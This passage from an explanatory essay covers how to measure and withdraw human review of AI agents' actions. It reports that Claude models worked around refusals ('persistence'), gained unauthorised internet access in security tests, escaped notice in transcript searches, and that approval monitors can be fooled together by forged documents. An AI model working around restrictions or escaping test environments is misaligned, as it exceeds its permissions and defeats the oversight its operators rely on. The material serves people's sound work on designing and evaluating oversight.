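Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. At any checkpoint, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else. If a reviewer stops 89% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries three times succeeds about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). A catch rate per action can therefore overstate how often the reviewer prevents the harm. Repeated refusals are a good reason to end the task or call a person.

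### What review after the fact can find

The 81 days before the police heard about the tip show the main weakness of reviewing actions afterwards. It makes nobody wait and works well for a bad edit that someone can reverse next week, but it can't withdraw a message before anyone reads it.

Searching transcripts afterwards can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search left out some transcripts with internet access, so Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January 2026, until August.

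It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. The known cases acted as seeded errors, but there were only four, all from tests built by the same partner. A method that catches half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time.

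Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had a 96% chance of missing all four cases. Finding such rare cases requires an automated search of all the transcripts.

Anthropic has since moved part of this work to the moment when the agent acts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The person sees few cases, most of which are presumably worth reviewing, and the agent can't do more damage before the person responds. But this monitor probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because that test deliberately gave the model access to live web pages.

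### How to withdraw a checkpoint

Suppose the online shop's agent also changes 50,000 prices a month, and an employee approves each change. The reviews cost $25,000 a month, and the manager wants to know whether the shop could do without them.

The manager should first define the harm as a countable event, such as "a customer buys a product below cost because of a wrong price". The shop can find these cases by comparing order prices with what it paid suppliers. The manager should also ask what else the approval is for. If the law requires it, or if it stops an employee from giving friends a secret discount, a low catch rate is a reason to improve or replace the approval rather than simply drop it.

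Next, the manager estimates the average loss per change. If one change in 2,000 is harmful and costs $2,000, the average loss is $1, and a 50-cent review breaks even if it catches half of the harmful changes. If the average loss were below 50 cents, the manager could skip measuring the catch rate, because even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the losses prevented.

To measure the added catch rate, the shop mixes 200 wrong prices that its automatic checks have missed into the employees' normal work. If employees catch 30, the added catch rate is about 15%, give or take five percentage points. This is far below 50%, so the shop doesn't need a larger test. The reviews prevent about $7,500 in losses a month and cost more than three times that.

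Before dropping the reviews, the shop should try to improve them. It could show reviewers the old price, the new price and the supplier's price side by side, and repeat the test. An automatic rule that holds back any price below cost might catch more errors than the employees do. If it does, the shop can ask a person to review only the prices the rule holds back.

Wrong prices are reversible enough that the shop could let a random half of price changes skip approval, without letting the people who write the agent's instructions know which ones. Detecting a 15% difference in harm would take about 1.3 million changes in each group, or more than four years. The shop could detect a doubling within two months, with about 47,000 changes in each group. The trial is therefore useful mainly for catching a large, unexpected increase in harm, such as one caused by a kind of error that the seeded errors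 didn't include.

If there is no such surprise, the shop can stop requiring approval in stages, first for 90% of changes and then for 98%. The plan for Utah's prescription pilot also reduces review in stages, but each stage ends after a fixed number of patients. It would be better to base the move to the next stage on a measured catch rate and a count of harm.

The last 2% of reviews are worth keeping for a while. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. Employees who haven't checked a price for a year may be of little help if the shop needs them to do it again. The shop can also place new seeded errors in the remaining reviews.

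The manager should decide in advance when to restore approval, because people easily find excuses for a bad month once they are used to the savings. If the shop expects 25 wrong prices a month without approval, it could restore approval after any month with 36 or more. Chance alone would cause this about once in four years. The shop could also restore approval after a single loss above $20,000, or when the agent is given a new power, such as issuing refunds. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent and undo its changes immediately, without having to convince the manager who approved the savings.

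### Rare disasters, new models and shared blind spots

This procedure can't establish that a rare disaster won't happen. With the numbers from the first table, about 800 clean edits would show that an approval prompt for edits isn't worth keeping. For deletions of live data, the same reasoning requires 15,000 clean cases at a 5% catch rate, which would take more than 20 years at two deletions a day. An average loss also understates the danger if a single mistake could bankrupt the company.

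For such actions, a good record is not enough to drop approval, and the company shouldn't skip approval at random. Seeding still works, because the tester can invent a disaster that has never happened. The company can also limit the loss without knowing its probability. An agent with a spending limit of $500 a day can't lose $50,000 in an afternoon. If deleted tables stay recoverable for 30 days, the company has a month to notice the mistake. These measures protect more than an approval prompt that lets 95% of harmful deletions through.

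A second difficulty is that the agent changes. Anthropic's incidents and tests in 2026 involved versions 4.6, 4.7 and 5 of its Opus model, and a clean record with one version may not hold for the next. When it changes models, the shop can keep using the old version while the new one repeats a set of recorded tasks on a copy of the database, and then start the new one at an earlier stage of withdrawal. Much of the earlier testing remains useful because the employees and their screens haven't changed. But the seeds need updating, because a better model may make fewer obvious mistakes and still make subtle ones.

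Reid and colleagues warn that an automated reviewer can make the same errors as the system it evaluates, or agree with it too readily. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that when several models read the same forged document, it fools them together. The paper recommends independent sources of evidence and a fixed rule engine that text cannot manipulate.

Anthropic's reviewer improved when it received more information of this kind. It now checks whether code is being sent to a public or private destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After Anthropic made such changes, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

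Putting a person behind the automated reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a person who reads the same text can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues used a Claude model to assess which checks would have reached the error in the failed runs. The results were 33% for human review and 74% for an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored, but nobody reran the tasks to test these assessments. A person is most likely to add something if they know a fact that neither model has, such as which customer records the company promised a court it would keep.
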